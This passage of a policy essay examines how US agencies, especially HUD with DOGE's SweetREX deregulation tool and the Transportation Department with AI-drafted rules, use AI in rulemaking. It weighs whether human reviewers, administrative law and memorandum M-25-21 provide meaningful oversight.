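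IPIC's form, as The Guardian described it, favours whatever the tool recommends, whereas HUD's form favoured deletion even when the tool recommended keeping a section. A HUD reviewer could overrule the model in one sentence to delete a rule, but needed three or four sentences to keep one, and then had to search the remaining text for clauses to cut.

DOGE could reasonably ask officials to justify a rule that no statute requires, since elected governments may repeal regulations and officials who have run a programme for years may defend its rules out of habit. Asking for less justification when a reviewer wants to delete a provision that the model classifies as legally required is much harder to justify, because a mistaken deletion could put the department in breach of a statute.

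The nine criteria for repeal also required the model to judge, among other things, whether a rule's costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits and whether it impedes economic development. But the slide on the model's inputs lists only statutes and related legal authorities. Those texts can help show whether Congress required a heating standard, but not what the standard costs landlords or how many tenants it keeps warm.

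### Minutes per section and the lawyers' share

According to the July presentation, the tool made decisions on 1,083 sections at HUD in under two weeks. Ten eight-hour working days contain 4,800 minutes, so one person reviewing full time would have had at most 4.4 minutes per section. HUD would have needed about seven full-time reviewers to give each section half an hour. The number of reviewers is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual time per section.

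Half an hour might be plenty for an obsolete form but far too little for a rule on mortgage discrimination. One HUD employee reported several errors, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. The tool had misread the law and wrongly flagged the people who drafted some regulations as having misunderstood it. A reviewer can catch that kind of error only by reading the statute, the research DOGE promised to automate.

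HUD's lawyers were less involved at the start of the process than at the end. They would join discussions of the program staff's suggested changes "at times", when available. A lawyer then had to sign off each section in the spreadsheet, and lawyers edited the notices that the software drafted. In the slides, lawyers' time fell from 30 hours per section to 1.2, including 12 minutes to analyse and answer more than 100,000 public comments. According to the Daily Beast, the presentation also included an assurance that the tool was "vetted and endorsed by DOGE lawyers". Those lawyers worked for the body promoting the tool, so their endorsement was no substitute for review by HUD's own lawyers.

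FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* gives larger figures for the comments: 36 hours without the tool and 2.4 with it. These look like totals for the entire process, because they match the presentation's claims of fifteen times the output and a 93 per cent saving. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the assumptions about comments were "wildly incorrect" because the work often took weeks even on urgent rules, a criticism that applies even more strongly to the 12-minute figure.

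It is unclear whether HUD has repealed anything based on the tool's recommendations. FedScoop found no mention of the tool in the department's public list of AI systems, and HUD did not answer questions about the tool.

### Drafting new rules at the Transportation Department

The Transportation Department plans to have AI write rules as well. AutoConnectedCar's *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026) reports that staff at a December 2025 demonstration watched Google's Gemini produce a draft proposal in minutes, though its output often lacked text that the law requires. The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, said "we don't need the perfect rule" and wanted one that was "good enough", according to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used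 AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished when the story appeared.

Missing legal text is easier to fix than a plausible but wrong safety threshold. A lawyer with a checklist will notice missing text, and newer models probably omit it less often, but finding a wrong threshold takes an engineer who knows the subject, and such engineers may be scarce. According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the administration is turning to AI to pursue ambitious regulatory goals while slashing the federal workforce.

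"Good enough" is not an absurd standard, since human drafters don't write perfect rules either and delaying a safety rule can lead to deaths. But the department needs a way to test whether AI drafts meet it. It could give experts AI and human drafts of rules it has already issued, without saying which are which, and count the serious errors in each.

### Contesting a rule and contesting a decision

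An American agency must normally publish a proposed rule or repeal, accept comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones. People or companies harmed by the change can then ask a federal court to set it aside. In 1983 insurers, including State Farm, won such a case in the Supreme Court after the Transportation Department's road safety agency scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had not properly considered requiring airbags alone. In its slides, DOGE promised HUD staff that the tool's findings would "protect you in court", but a challenger could use the same spreadsheet to argue that the decision to delete came before the reasons for it.

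People contesting a decision about themselves have different rights from people affected by a general rule. In 1915 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not guarantee each person a hearing when the government makes a general rule. Suppose that Maria rents a subsidised flat in the United States, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposes to delete a rule requiring landlords to repair heating. At her eviction hearing, the judge must consider her evidence about the boiler. In the rulemaking, her comment might be one of 100,000. SweetREX would group it with similar comments, and HUD's lawyers would choose which arguments to include in the final rule. However, if she later challenged the deletion in court and won, every tenant protected by the repair rule could benefit, while winning her eviction case would save only her own home.

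The shorter procedures leave less time to object. An interim final rule takes effect on publication, and the public comments afterwards. HUD's reviewers could recommend an interim final rule for urgent changes, or a "direct final rule" for changes unlikely to attract serious objections. A reviewer with a few minutes per section would have to predict which changes would attract such objections.

People on IPIC's list have neither kind of protection when they are selected. They may be able to contest a later removal decision, but they would not usually learn that a business rule had moved their file to the top, and the public does not get to comment on the rule.

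### Green's case against relying on the reviewer

Green based the argument for institutional oversight on a survey of 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine. Others require that officials keep the discretion to override the machine, or that their involvement be "meaningful".

Green's first objection is that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. They accept bad advice, override good advice and struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is. Explanations don't reliably help, because they can make people trust a wrong answer more. The second objection is that the policies can spread the faulty algorithms they are meant to restrain, because an official's oversight makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor blame that official when the tool causes harm.

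Green's alternative has two stages. Before using a tool, the agency must write a justification that explains why an algorithm suits the decision at all and gives evidence that human review works. The public or its representatives then review the justification, and the agency may use the tool only if they approve it. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, whereas usually an agency adopts a tool and outsiders spend years trying to show that human review fails.

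The Home Office could meet the evidence requirement by planting wrong recommendations among closed cases and counting how many of them caseworkers reject. HUD would have had more trouble at the first stage, where it would have had to explain why a model with no data on costs should be used to compare costs and benefits, and why keeping a rule requires more writing than deleting one.

Green wants agencies to prove that human review works in the setting where they plan to rely on it, but does not propose removing people. A trial like the one in Dane County is the sort of evidence an agency would need. The judge's decisions there compared well with what the formula would have done alone, so critics of Green can cite the trial to show that human review is useful in some settings.

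Delay is a more serious problem for the proposal. Trials take years, models change within months, and the existing process has usually never passed a test either. If an agency with a large backlog must test a tool but not the decisions of its overworked staff, people may wait longer for worse decisions. A fairer rule would compare the tool and its reviewers with current practice, and require less evidence for tasks whose errors are easy to reverse.

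Green's first stage cannot alone solve the problem SweetREX raises. The administration's leadership pressed for rules to be deleted, and it would also have overseen any internal justification. An agency that treats deletion as the default can write a favourable report about its own safeguards. Approval has to come from somebody the agency does not control, such as a legislature, but even legislative approval protects little when the majority wants the same result.

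### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to take over in a confusing situation after years of relying on automation for most of the flying. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes.

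HUD's spreadsheet recorded the email addresses of each section's policy and legal reviewers, so they would be easy to find if a repeal later turned out to be unlawful. The slides told the reviewers they were "in full control", but they hadn't chosen the model, written the criteria, made deletion the default or set the pace.

The Home Office likewise states that the final decision always rests with the caseworker. But the caseworker can act as a crumple zone, absorbing the blame for an error, only if somebody notices the error. A migrant who doesn't know about IPIC cannot blame the caseworker or anyone else, so it is more likely that nobody answers for it.

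Elish's idea can also excuse too much. An official who signs without reading might call herself a crumple zone even though she had the time and power to check. The two supervisors in *Cork v Smith* could have looked up a short rule on a free website, and the judge was right to hold them responsible. Crootof and colleagues suggest asking whether the person had the power, information, judgment and time to decide. That test distinguishes the supervisors from a HUD reviewer with five minutes and no access to a lawyer. Removing personal responsibility altogether would also be a mistake, because an official who must answer for a decision has a reason to resist a bad tool.

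### The current US federal rules

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on how federal agencies may use AI. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on matters such as civil rights, housing or safety. The definition applies whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer.

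Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. They must also provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, where appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. After a one-year compliance period, agencies must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet these requirements, unless they have a waiver. The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum had also required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. The 2025 list of minimum practices omits that duty, which makes it harder to appeal.

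Testing and impact assessment cover part of Green's first stage. But the memorandum does not require evidence that human oversight catches errors, and no outside body has to approve the system. The agency's own chief AI officer can grant the waivers, although the agency must report them to the budget office.

The memorandum doesn't clearly cover rulemaking either. ProPublica noted that neither the memorandum nor the administration's other AI documents explicitly called for using AI to write regulations. A tool that selects housing rules for repeal arguably affects people's access to housing. HUD could reply that the tool's output was advice and not a "principal basis" for any repeal, but that would be difficult to argue because HUD told reviewers to start from the deletions the tool proposed.
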